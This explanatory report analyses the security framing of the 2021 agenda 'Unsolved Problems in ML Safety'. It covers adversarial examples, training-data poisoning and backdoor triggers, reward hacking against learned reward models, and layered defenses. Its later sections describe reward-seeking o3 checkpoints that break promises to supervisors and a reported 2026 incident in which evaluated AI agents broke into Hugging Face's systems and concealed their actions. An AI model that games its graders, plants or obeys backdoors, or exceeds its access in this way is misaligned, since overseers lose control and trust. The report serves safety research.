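# The security framing in "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt, 2021)

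## The paper and its sources in security and safety engineering

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) is a research agenda on the safety of machine learning (ML) by Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt. In ML, software learns its behavior from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The authors posted the first version on 28 September 2021 and the last revision on 16 June 2022. They ran no experiments for this position paper, and argue from other researchers' results and the history of other industries.

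"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" divides the field into four areas. Robustness researchers try to build models that withstand attackers, unusual situations and rare extreme events. Monitoring research gives human operators ways to detect misuse, judge a model's predictions and find unknown abilities or flaws in the model. Alignment researchers try to build models that represent and safely pursue human values, which are hard to specify. Systemic safety research uses ML to make a model's surroundings safer, for example by defending computers against cyberattacks.

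Two of the four authors had spent years on attacks and defenses. Carlini, at Google, broke other researchers' defenses for ML models and had begun to study how attackers can plant poisoned examples in training data. Steinhardt, at UC Berkeley, had worked on defenses with mathematical guarantees and on testing models against attacks their designers did not foresee. Hendrycks, a doctoral student at Berkeley, built benchmarks for how models cope with corrupted or unfamiliar inputs. Schulman, at OpenAI, worked on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error.

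### Hazards, threats and adversaries

The agenda draws on safety engineering, which deals with accidents, and on computer security, which deals with attacks. A companion guide, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), defines terms that help tell the two apart. A hazard is a source of danger with the potential to harm. Exposure is how much people, property or systems come into contact with a hazard, and vulnerability is how susceptible they are to damage from it. A threat is a hazard with the intent to exploit a vulnerability.

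Threats differ from hazards in that they involve intent. A wet floor, an example from the 2021 agenda, is a hazard, while someone who wets the floor so that a guard will slip is a threat. A warning sign works well against the wet floor, but the person might respond to it by wetting the floor somewhere else. For the same reason, past accident rates are a fair guide to future accidents but a poor one to attacks, since an attacker can choose a failure that almost never happens by chance.

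Hendrycks and colleagues use the word "adversary" broadly, for "a person, system, or force that aims to attack, subvert, or deceive." Adversaries are one of five kinds of hazard in their appendix, along with known unknowns, unknown unknowns, long-tail events and hazards that emerge as a system grows. The definition can include machines as well as criminals, and Hendrycks and colleagues apply it to machines when discussing alignment.

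In computer security, the habit of looking for threats is called the security mindset. In *The Security Mindset* (2008), the security writer Bruce Schneier recalls opening an ant farm with a friend and finding a card to fill in so that the company could post the ants. His friend was surprised that anyone mails ants, but Schneier noticed that the company would send live ants to any address a stranger wrote on the card. He argues that engineers think about how to make things work, while the security mindset means thinking about how someone could make them fail.

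Several commenters on the essay objected that good engineers think about failure all the time. Another commenter, Pat Cahalan, replied that engineers ask what happens when lightning strikes a power line, but the lightning is not trying to defeat them. Cahalan also conceded that the engineers' advice may be better in practice, because natural failures are often orders of magnitude more likely than malicious ones.

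Ross Anderson and Roger Needham had already worked out the distinction in detail in *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995). They studied cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages that computers use to identify users and approve transactions. These protocols can have flaws even when they are short enough to look easy to get right. One large British bank wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip, so that cash machines could check it while the mainframe was busy overnight. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number, so a thief with a card encoder put someone else's account number on his own card, typed his own PIN and withdrew the victim's money. Random damage to a card would almost never produce that combination, so ordinary reliability testing would probably have missed the flaw.

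Anderson and Needham use "Satan's computer" for a network under an opponent's control and "Murphy's computer" for one that merely goes wrong. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, described a similar contrast in programming, where a reliable program must survive random errors and a secure one must survive an intelligent adversary who keeps causing the worst failure at the worst moment. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Anderson and Needham for the idea that a system able to withstand a worst-case opponent may also cope better with rare accidents, which both papers present only as a possibility.

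Security engineers also write a threat model, which describes what an attacker knows, wants and can do. If it is wrong, they put their effort into defending against the wrong threats. Anderson found this problem in retail banking systems, whose failures he surveyed in *Why Cryptosystems Fail*. The designers had prepared for code-breaking and other technical attacks, but most frauds came from errors in implementation and management.

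The final version of "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" does not contain the phrase "security mindset," and "threat model" appears only in the title of a cited work. This report uses the label "security framing" to describe the paper's reasoning rather than its wording.

### The case for starting early

Hendrycks and colleagues open by arguing that safety research cannot wait, because about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety occur early in its development. If designers turn to safety late, unsafe choices are already built deep into the system.

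The number is less precise than it looks. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" attributes it to a 1984 report on aircraft acquisition by F. R. Frola and C. O. Miller, and also cites a 2012 book by Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. But *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts* (Fleming and Leveson, 2015) gives 70–80% as an estimate from "the defense community," and a chart in it credits Frola and Miller with 80%. NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013) gives 70 to 90%. The sources also differ on what counts as "early". NASA includes everything up to architectural design, while Fleming and Leveson refer to early concept development. The number is a rule of thumb from experienced people, and the argument should not depend on its precision.

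The mechanism behind it is more convincing. Fleming and Leveson explain that once engineers have settled the basic design, they can only add expensive redundancy or excessive margins. But they also describe an obstacle that "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" doesn't mention. The standard tools of hazard analysis need design detail that doesn't exist early in a project. One preliminary analysis of a new air traffic system listed "human error" among the causes of hazards, which is true of nearly every system and so doesn't help a designer.

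The argument for early research also moves from a single system to a whole field. An early decision about an airframe lasts as long as that airframe flies. ML developers train new models often and can drop a bad choice in the next one, unless it has spread into shared tools, habits and the models that other people build on. The argument applies to the whole field only if early choices persist in this way.

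"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" uses the Internet as its example of a system designed without early attention to safety. According to the paper, the Internet's designers built an academic tool with neither safety nor security in mind, and after decades of patches its protection is still incomplete and increasingly complex. Schneier similarly lists internet protocols among products whose designers were too busy making them work to focus on security. A year later, Hendrycks and Mazeika made the milder claim that the designers of many early protocols did not plan for safety and security, and that the Internet is far less secure than it could have been. That claim is easier to defend, but it leaves open how much early attention would have helped. Anderson and Needham examined protocols that specialists had written expressly for security, and many of those failed anyway.

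Those failures do support the next premise, that expert review is not enough and a solution must also stand the test of time. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of Alfred Kempe's peer-reviewed proof of the four color theorem, which holds that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring regions differ. Kempe published his proof a century before anyone proved the theorem, and it went unchallenged for years until someone found a flaw.

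Anderson and Needham supply closer parallels. In a protocol that Denning and Sacco proposed in 1982, a user called Alice signs a temporary key together with a timestamp, encrypts the result for Bob and sends it. Bob can remove the outer encryption, encrypt the signed key and timestamp again for a third person, and impersonate Alice until the timestamp expires. Nobody noticed this flaw for twelve years, and a flaw in a protocol that Needham had helped to design went unnoticed for seventeen.

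People exposed these errors by attacking the protocols for years, which was possible because a published protocol stays the same. A model that its developer replaces after a year cannot pass a twelve-year test, but a training method or a type of defense might, so the premise makes most sense as a claim about methods and defenses.

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" next argues that engineers cannot rely on existing software practice for ML. Programmers write explicit instructions for ordinary software, but an ML model runs on weights, which are numbers set during training, and nobody can read the model's rules from them. Developers test models case by case, which covers few of the situations a model may meet. They cannot fix an error with a short patch, and they struggle to locate its cause because a model has no separate modules. Models can also gain abilities that nobody planned. Methods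 for electromechanical hardware did not carry over to software, so the paper expects that software methods will not carry over to ML.

This is the strongest premise. Fleming and Leveson describe the earlier transition similarly, saying that engineers developed the traditional tools when mechanical failure was the main cause of accidents, whereas in software-heavy systems hazards also arise from interactions between parts that all work as intended. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" contains some tension, since it takes its first premise from aircraft procurement and then warns against relying on older practice. The two positions are compatible if general principles transfer better than particular techniques, but the paper does not spell this out.

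Finally, "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" uses the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of how competition rewards shortcuts. According to the paper, Boeing was trying to keep pace with competitors when it made unsafe design choices and pressured inspectors, and two crashes within five months killed 346 people. The paper adds that governments usually write robust safety rules only after a catastrophe, and that lobbying or fear of foreign rivals can delay regulation.

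One case shows that competition can defeat safety in a heavily regulated industry, but it is little evidence of how often that happens. Aviation's wider safety record is good, even though airlines and manufacturers competed throughout. Fleming and Leveson call current flight-critical systems "remarkably safe" and credit slow adoption of new technology, careful use of automation, learning from experience and loose connections between components. Very little on that list describes ML, which should worry ML researchers. ML developers adopt new methods quickly and have a short record to learn from.

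Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the field needs a large safety research community. Ready-made methods would make safe systems cheaper, which would reduce the pressure to cut corners, and regulators could set higher standards if they knew that companies could meet them. This conclusion holds without the 75% figure. It depends much more on the claim that ML needs its own methods, and on the assumption that researchers can develop some of them before the most dangerous systems exist.

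### From accidents to attackers

An intelligent opponent hardly appears in that opening argument outside the passage on the Internet. Every disaster named in the argument is an accident, including Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In this respect the introduction resembles *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 agenda that Schulman and Steinhardt wrote with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Paul Christiano and Dan Mané.

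"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behavior that results from poor design. Its running example is a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because its objective leaves vases out, or disable its own vision if it is rewarded for seeing no mess. The paper also covers how to supervise a system when human feedback is expensive, how a system can explore without doing damage, and how it should behave in surroundings unlike its training. It lists attacks on ML systems by malicious adversaries in its related work, under security.

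Five years after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" treated malicious users, hidden sabotage of models and cyberattacks as ordinary research problems alongside accidents. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their agenda as a revised and expanded collection of concrete problems. It extends the earlier themes of robustness and parts of alignment, and adds the unplanned abilities of large models and the safety of the setting in which people use them.

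### Writing for machine learning researchers

The intended readers also influenced the choice of problems. In issue 167 of the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI alignment research, Hendrycks explained that the authors wrote for the ML research community and wanted to recruit from it. He thought that more than a third of ML researchers should work on safety, and that the field should take AI at least as seriously as the safety of nuclear power plants. A small circle within effective altruism, the movement where much of the early concern about AI risk took hold, could not supply the thousands of people needed.

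The authors left out the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) because most academics and many industry researchers would have stopped reading. They kept existential risk, the risk of permanently curtailing humanity's long-term potential, implicit or called it "permanent catastrophe." Hendrycks proposed to win people over with interesting problems and prestige instead of philosophical arguments, and gave work on adversaries as an example of research useful in both the near and the long term. He also said that the authors had used systems theory to argue about the danger that a system comes to pursue its own goals, because they expected other researchers to find this approach more convincing.

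The paper's security and engineering language therefore served partly to persuade, and is not a full record of its authors' motives. This does not weaken the arguments, because the flaws they identify in models are flaws whatever one thinks about extinction. By 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika were writing for people already interested in existential risk, and put "X-Risk" in the title.

Hendrycks also said that he had begun collecting ideas for the agenda five years earlier, and that he had needed about a year to get his bearings after OpenAI released GPT-3, a large language model, in 2020. He thought the document would have been far more confused if he had written it in the autumn of 2020, which is somewhat at odds with the case for haste.

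## Attackers and optimizers as adversaries

If one input in a million makes a model fail, a user who tries 1,000 random inputs has about a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. An attacker who automates 10 million random tries will almost certainly find one, since the chance of missing every time is about 1 in 22,000. But attackers rarely have to search at random. If they can see how the model's output shifts with each small change to an input, they can use each result to choose the next input, and they need far fewer tries.

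*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini et al., 2019) observes that even where ML is more accurate than people, an adversary can often reduce its accuracy to that of random guessing. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* distinguishes failures that happen by chance from failures found by search. It applies this distinction to people who attack models and then, more controversially, to the training process.

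### Attacks on a model's inputs

Most research on adversarial robustness in 2021 used a narrow threat model. The attacker takes an image *x* that a classifier labels correctly and adds a change *δ* that makes the classifier label it wrongly. The size of the change, measured by its ℓp norm, must stay within a small limit *ε*, written ‖*δ*‖ₚ ≤ *ε*. With *p* = 2, the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. With *p* = ∞, it is the largest change to any single pixel value, and a common limit is 8/255, which lets the attacker alter every value by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. People can hardly see such a change, so the correct label stays the same.

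Hendrycks and colleagues accept that simplified problems help drive progress, but warn against focusing on attacks that make changes too small to notice. A malware author needs only a program that the detector misses, and it doesn't have to look almost identical to a harmless one. Someone evading a copyright filter can rotate an image or distort it in some new way. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore call for defenses against visible changes and against attacks that the defender has not seen before.

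"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" also suggests threat models that make defense easier. Many attacks assume full access to the network, but an outsider may only be able to send inputs and read outputs. If the developer keeps the model private, a practical defense may be possible against attackers who can make few or no queries. In a self-driving car with several cameras, a defender could also look for inconsistencies between their images.

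Progress has been slow even on the narrow problem. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 98 hardened models at the 8/255 limit on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. The most robust model classifies 93.6% of untouched images correctly and 75.3% of attacked ones.

Carlini returned to the subject with Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in a position paper, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. They argue that large language models (LLMs) have made adversarial problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. Nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer, and any text can be an attack, so there is no equivalent of *ε*. Human experts still find stronger attacks than automated search does. Researchers often use a second LLM to judge whether an attack worked, but the judge makes mistakes and may also be open to attack. Companies update their models without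 notice, so others cannot repeat the test. Newer models may resist typical attacks better, but most can still produce harmful output under a determined attack.

In their 2021 agenda, Carlini and his co-authors urged researchers to look beyond ℓp attacks, but Rando and colleagues now recommend formal, well-defined subproblems for scientific work, because researchers can measure progress on them. They would reserve attacks on messy real systems for cases where the potential harm is clear. They also present an opposing view, that the problems look harder because the field is finally working on real ones. The agenda was probably right about which attacks matter, but researchers who followed it gave up their best way to measure progress.

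Some adversaries want to use a model's abilities for harm and have no need to fool it. Hendrycks and colleagues mention social manipulation, research on new weapons and cyberattacks. They propose addressing this misuse with anomaly detection, which flags inputs or behavior unlike anything seen before. Malicious users have a reason to try new tactics, since operators can more easily recognize and block familiar ones. A detector could switch the system to a safe fallback and pass the case to a person. It must raise few false alarms, or operators will start to ignore it. In 2021, detectors for large images could not even reliably flag random noise as unusual. Malicious users with their own ML tools can also look for behavior that seems normal.

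### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also act before the model exists. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a face-recognition system that controls entry to a building and works correctly for almost everyone, but has a planted backdoor that admits anyone wearing a particular piece of jewelry. Ordinary testing would miss the backdoor for the same reason it misses a one-in-a-million failure, but the attacker already knows the input that triggers it and doesn't need to search for it.

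An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning training data. Developers train models on text, code and images collected from the Internet, and anyone can upload a few crafted examples to a public site. Many products are built on a small number of large models, so one compromised model could spread the backdoor widely. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a contest in which researchers play both attackers, who hide backdoors, and auditors, who try to find them. This would test detectors against attackers who adapt to them, as well as against known backdoors.

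Later experiments suggest that the agenda was right to worry about "a few" examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens, or pieces of text. They found that the number of poisoned documents needed stayed roughly constant as the dataset grew, so an attacker who targets a larger model needs a smaller share of its data. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the data.

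*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found cases where adding clean data does harm. The researchers told a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture gave German answers to 72% of test prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training longer on the 5,000 lists alone did not produce the effect.

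They explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task (listing numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael) always occur together, so one cannot tell from the data which of them goes with German. If *a* is the weight on the task and *b* the weight on the trigger, the poisoned examples fix only their sum. Regularization, a preference for small weights built into training, favors putting most of the sum on the task. A test with ordinary questions then finds nothing, because they don't involve listing numbers. In the clean lists, the task appears without German, which pushes *a* toward zero and shifts the weight to *b*.

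The effect also appeared with a harmful trait. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of gaming a test, each with an instruction that asked for this behavior. Under that instruction, the trained model gave broadly misaligned answers 6.7% of the time. The rate rose to 15.7% when only 20% of a training set of the same size consisted of these examples and the rest had clean answers. The rate under a normal instruction did not change.

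The models were small, and the effect was strongest when the clean data closely resembled the poison. It also needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. Even so, it creates a problem for one of the agenda's proposals, to build tools that detect poisoned data. An auditor could train a model on a suspicious batch, see no change and pass the batch, even though the same examples would create a backdoor in a model trained on the full dataset. Auditors would have to test the data in the mixture the developer plans to train on.

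### From attackers to optimizers

An appendix table in the agenda marks six of its twelve problems as reducing the hazard called "Adversaries & Deception": adversarial robustness, anomaly detection, representative model outputs (which covers honesty), hidden functionality, proxy gaming and ML for cybersecurity. The six include all three monitoring problems but only one of the five alignment problems, proxy gaming, so the case for treating alignment as a security problem depends heavily on that problem.

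The argument about proxy gaming is short, and it has four steps:

1. Developers may give an AI system its goal through a learned reward, which is a neural network trained to score outcomes by how much people value them.
2. Neural networks have errors that a search can find and exploit, as adversarial examples show.
3. If a developer trains a second system to maximize the learned reward, that training is a search for high scores, and it pushes the system toward any error that gives one.
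4. Developers should therefore make learned rewards adversarially robust and regularly test them for loopholes.

These steps do not involve a human attacker. In his comments on the agenda, Hendrycks described proxy gaming as the link between adversarial robustness and existential risk.

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" illustrates proxy gaming with a boat-racing video game. An agent trained to maximize its score went the wrong way, caught fire and hit other boats, yet scored highly without finishing the race. The example supports the third step because training produced this result even though nobody intended it. It isn't evidence for or against the second step, because the reward was the game's own score and not a neural network.

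Chatbots provide better evidence. Developers commonly train them by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the chatbot to score well on it. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026), which cites the agenda, notes that RLHF systematically amplifies the reward model's errors because the reward is the only target.

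*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested the argument more directly by training a language model to find answers that a reward model scored highly but that were probably bad. In the main experiment, a stronger reward model stood in for human judgment. An attack succeeded if the weaker model preferred an answer that the stronger one ranked lower. The dedicated attacker succeeded on at least 99% of 128 prompts, compared with about 8% for a chatbot trained for too long on the same reward. Against three leading reward models, the attacker succeeded more than 80% of the time, and some of the answers those models rated highly had no punctuation.

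The gap between 99% and 8% supports the second step and weakens the third. Reward models have plenty of exploitable errors, but ordinary training searches for them much less thoroughly than a deliberate attack does. The recommendation still did well when Bukharin and colleagues added the attacker's answers to the reward model's training data as examples of bad answers. After two rounds their attack no longer worked, though a different one might. Chatbots could then train on the retrained reward model for three times as many steps before they began to exploit its errors.

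*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) sets up a contest similar to the one the agenda proposed for backdoors. One model, the Hacker, searches for flaws in a reward model, while another, the Auditor, learns to recognize answers that exploit them. During normal training, the Auditor then lowers the reward for suspicious answers. A Hacker that had learned to game coding tasks also became more sycophantic, although nobody had rewarded it for flattery, which suggests that developers cannot treat each loophole as a separate bug.

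These experiments don't close the gap between the second step and the fourth. In an ℓp attack, the correct answer is known because the picture has barely changed. A system that maximizes a learned reward can produce outcomes that nobody has judged, and there may be no agreed score for the reward model to get right. People can also be deceived, so even a perfectly robust model of human approval would reward a convincing lie. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize the problem of deception and propose monitoring to help with it, including anomaly detection and research on honesty.

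### Objections to the analogy

Developers build the optimizer and can limit it, whereas an intruder chooses his own methods. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, makes a related objection in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), which replies to Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to end humanity, and is not about "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety". Pope argues that training an AI to have good values is unlike computer security because there is usually no intelligence looking for flaws in the method. Attackers adapt to a security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks, so it soon blocks almost none. Pope considers an alignment technique that works 99% of the time close to a solution, because the training algorithm does not change in response. He does see an adversarial problem after release, from users who try to make a model misbehave.

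This is a good reply to anyone who imagines the training algorithm as an enemy, but it is less effective against the agenda, whose argument requires only that the algorithm performs a search. The two 99% figures also measure different things. If a technique produces a good model in 99 of 100 training runs, the developer will probably get a good model. If a reward model scores 99 of 100 answers correctly, training can still push the chatbot toward the hundredth, because that answer gets more reward than it deserves. Pope concedes part of this, noting that developers often use learned rewards whose exact shape they don't know.

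Developers can and do limit the optimizer's search, however. In RLHF they usually maximize *R* − *βD*, where *R* is the average learned reward, *D* measures how far the chatbot has moved from its starting point, and *β* sets the penalty for moving. They can raise *β*, stop early or retrain the reward model when they notice gaming. Defenders have no such control over a human attacker. A tight limit also blocks real improvements, so developers have to weigh those improvements against the risk of gaming. Hendrycks lists criticisms of adversarial robustness in the follow-up post *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* (2022), but does not include this objection or reply to it directly.

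Hendrycks lists four other objections. One is that most researchers study particular changes to images and neglect unforeseen attacks and large distortions, which matches the criticism of ℓp research in the agenda. Another is that researchers have carried little knowledge over from images to text. Elsewhere in the post, he explains that attacks on images are the strongest available, and so best show what a powerful optimizer might do. That is a reason to study images, but it doesn't show that the defenses will transfer. The evidence since then is mixed. Bukharin and colleagues tried two existing text-classifier attacks on reward models, and both did poorly. But the general method of training on an attacker's successes carried over once they had built an attacker for reward models.

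Another criticism is that robust models are worse at their ordinary work, so a company that uses one has a worse product whenever nobody is attacking it. Hendrycks concedes that the loss is very large and says only that researchers are gradually reducing it. Bunzel measured it for 186 robust image models on four benchmarks. On unaltered images, they were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models of the same or a similar design, depending on the benchmark.

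Reward models may be different, because they face an optimizer throughout training. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared chatbots trained with ordinary reward models to chatbots trained with hardened ones. An LLM judge preferred the chatbots trained with hardened reward models, which had also drifted less from their starting point. For this use, robustness seems to improve the resulting chatbot. Human ratings would be more convincing, though, because the judge is also a learned proxy.

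The last criticism on the list is that two intelligent agents able to reason about each other will necessarily collude, so defending one against the other would be useless. Hendrycks remarks that honesty and transparency undercut collusion, but doesn't develop the point. The post also gives no argument that collusion is inevitable. A reward model that only produces scores is unlikely to collude. The objection would matter more if developers used capable agents to supervise other agents.

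### Models that track their graders

Ordinary training can produce a model that exploits a loophole in its reward without representing the reward. A model that works out what its grader prefers and acts on it would be closer to the adversary of computer security. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, tests for this. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader prefers. Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a reward-seeker and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior.

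To separate the two, the researchers changed the beliefs of two copies of a model by training each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, without safety training.

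A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded task completion and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty, a gap of 78 percentage points. Earlier in training, the figures were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points. Across 14 coding tests, mostly about style, later versions also sided with the grader more on average, though the trend varied by test. In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, to cheat for reward increased the average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 points.

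These results weaken Pope's claim that training involves no adversarial intelligence, but they don't overturn it. Unlike released models, these versions of o3 had no safety training. The test also cannot distinguish a model that pursues reward for its own sake from one that pursues it to protect some other goal, and only the second would resemble a hidden opponent.

The results are equally a problem for the agenda's remedy. Hendrycks expected that if a proxy became hard enough to game, the optimizer would have to pursue the real objective. A robust grader can produce that behavior in the situations it grades. But a model that only seeks reward also scores highly in those situations, so training does not push it to change, and Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model may behave quite differently where no grader is present.

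## Layered defenses and the security of surrounding systems

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that safety needs progress in all four areas of their agenda, so robust graders alone are not enough. A model with well-chosen goals may misapply them in an extreme event, an attacker may break into the software it runs on, and its operators may overlook an ability that nobody meant it to have.

### The risk formula

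In an appendix footnote, Hendrycks and colleagues describe risk as the product of a hazard's prevalence, people's exposure to it and its harmful effect. They use the wet floor again to illustrate this. A fan, which they compare to systemic safety, dries the floor sooner, so there are fewer wet floors to slip on. A warning sign, which they compare to monitoring, reduces exposure by keeping people away. Young adults face less risk than the elderly because they are less physically vulnerable, and they compare this sturdiness to robustness. The footnote has no floor example for alignment, which makes the system itself less dangerous, but flooring that stays rough when wet would fit.

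Hendrycks and Mazeika revised the formula in 2022:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

"Hazard" now covers both how common a danger is and how severe it is, and vulnerability is now a separate factor. A chemical company can use less dangerous chemicals (hazard), build its plant far from towns (exposure) and give workers protective clothing (vulnerability). In ML, alignment reduces the hazard the model itself poses, monitoring reduces exposure, robustness reduces vulnerability, and systemic safety can reduce all three.

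The "×" only means that the factors interact. Nobody has measured them in units that can be multiplied, so halving one doesn't necessarily halve the risk. This matters most when there is an opponent. A company that takes half its servers offline halves its exposure by one measure, but an attacker who needs only one way in will use a server that is still running.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also give an extended version that divides the result by people's ability to cope with an accident. They suggest that this ability may be zero if humanity loses control of a powerful AI system, which would make the risk limitless. Division by zero is undefined, so this is best read as meaning that some losses allow no recovery.

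### Layers that fail together

Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines." If a system succeeds with probability *p*, its number of nines is *k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*). A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, and one that works 99.99% of the time has four. Each extra nine means a tenth as many failures. If existential catastrophes occurred at random at a constant rate, one more nine would make civilization last ten times as long on average. They call this assumption simplistic. It fits accidents better than attacks, because attackers choose when to act.

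Some organizations already operate dangerous technology with very few failures. Hendrycks and colleagues point to the operators of nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which researchers call high reliability organizations. They expect that such organizations may one day run ML systems, using anomaly detectors to warn staff.

The main difficulty is alarm fatigue, in which operators stop responding because most alarms are false. Suppose a detector checks a million inputs a day, ten of which are harmful, and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Even if it catches all ten, it raises about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 1 alarm in 100 is real. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want detectors that help explain where an anomaly came from and whether it is dangerous or a nuisance. They also want calibrated models, whose predictions made with 70% confidence come true 70%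 of the time, so that operators know when to overrule them.

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" uses a "Swiss cheese" picture, which it calls highly simplified, to show how its research areas fit together. Each layer of protection is a slice with holes, and a hazard causes harm only if it passes through a hole in every slice.

A numerical example shows its main simplification. Suppose three layers each stop 90% of harmful inputs. If they fail independently, only 1 input in 1,000 gets past all three, so three layers with one nine each make a system with three nines. If all three miss the same inputs, 1 in 10 gets through and the second and third layers add nothing. Even a small overlap lets many more inputs through. If 1% of harmful inputs defeat every layer and the other failures are independent, about 1 in 93 gets through, which is just under two nines.

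Those rates apply to inputs that arrive by chance. An attacker who finds a shared hole can succeed almost every time until somebody closes it. Even with fully independent layers, 1,000 varied attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. An attacker who can see which layer blocked each attempt may be able to defeat the layers one at a time. That takes about 30 attempts on average instead of 1,000, provided that each new change doesn't undo the earlier successes.

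Layers of defense against an attacker need to have different weaknesses. Two filters trained on the same examples of harmful text probably share many weaknesses, while a filter and a strict limit on which files the model can open probably share fewer. Hendrycks and Mazeika list such limits under "least privilege," the principle that an agent should have only the permissions its task requires. Defenders also need to limit the number of attempts, reveal little about why an attempt failed, and respond before the attacker gets through the remaining layers.

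The last of these is often missing. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had red teams attack two operators of critical infrastructure with their permission. The Hacker News (2026), in *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing*, reports that the teams gained control of a whole network domain at both. Only one operator's security staff detected and contained the initial intrusion.

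Hendrycks and colleagues call their four problems interdependent, and expect anomaly detection to help against proxy gaming, cyberattacks and misuse. A way to evade anomaly detectors could therefore weaken several layers of defense at once.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

Layered defense has since become standard advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, from a group of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has its own Swiss cheese diagram. According to Help Net Security's summary in *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, the report describes layers in which developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and use watermarks and similar tags to help investigators after an incident. The group's Second Key Update (2025) had already found that developers were adopting this approach to limit the damage when a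 single safeguard fails.

These layers are easier to test than the slices in the 2021 picture because they are controls on a particular product, whereas the slices are areas of research. OpenAI describes the protections on its Astra model as a "safeguard stack" and gives a figure for one layer, the model's own refusals. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a rise from about 0.4 nines to 1.1. OpenAI also monitors activity across conversations and applies stricter rules to accounts it considers risky. The refusal rate doesn't measure how often an attack defeats the whole stack, because that depends on how many of the remaining 8.5% the other layers catch.

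Hendrycks and Mazeika also draw on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's broader view that safety is an emergent property of the whole system of people, machines and rules, not of any single part. Investigators who look for one "root cause" at the start of a chain of events will miss feedback loops and background conditions. Hendrycks and Mazeika list safety culture, the resources of safety teams and pressure from competitors among these conditions.

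The Swiss cheese model leaves out the ways that defenses in a real organization affect one another. A company that installs a new detector has added a layer, but if the detector raises too many false alarms, operators may start to ignore the older alarms too. The systems view also has a weakness. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that researchers shouldn't have to link their work directly to a particular failure. That is reasonable for work on safety culture, but it makes it hard to reject a claim that some piece of research improves safety indirectly.

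In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up, discussed the incident in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel said the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but it was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

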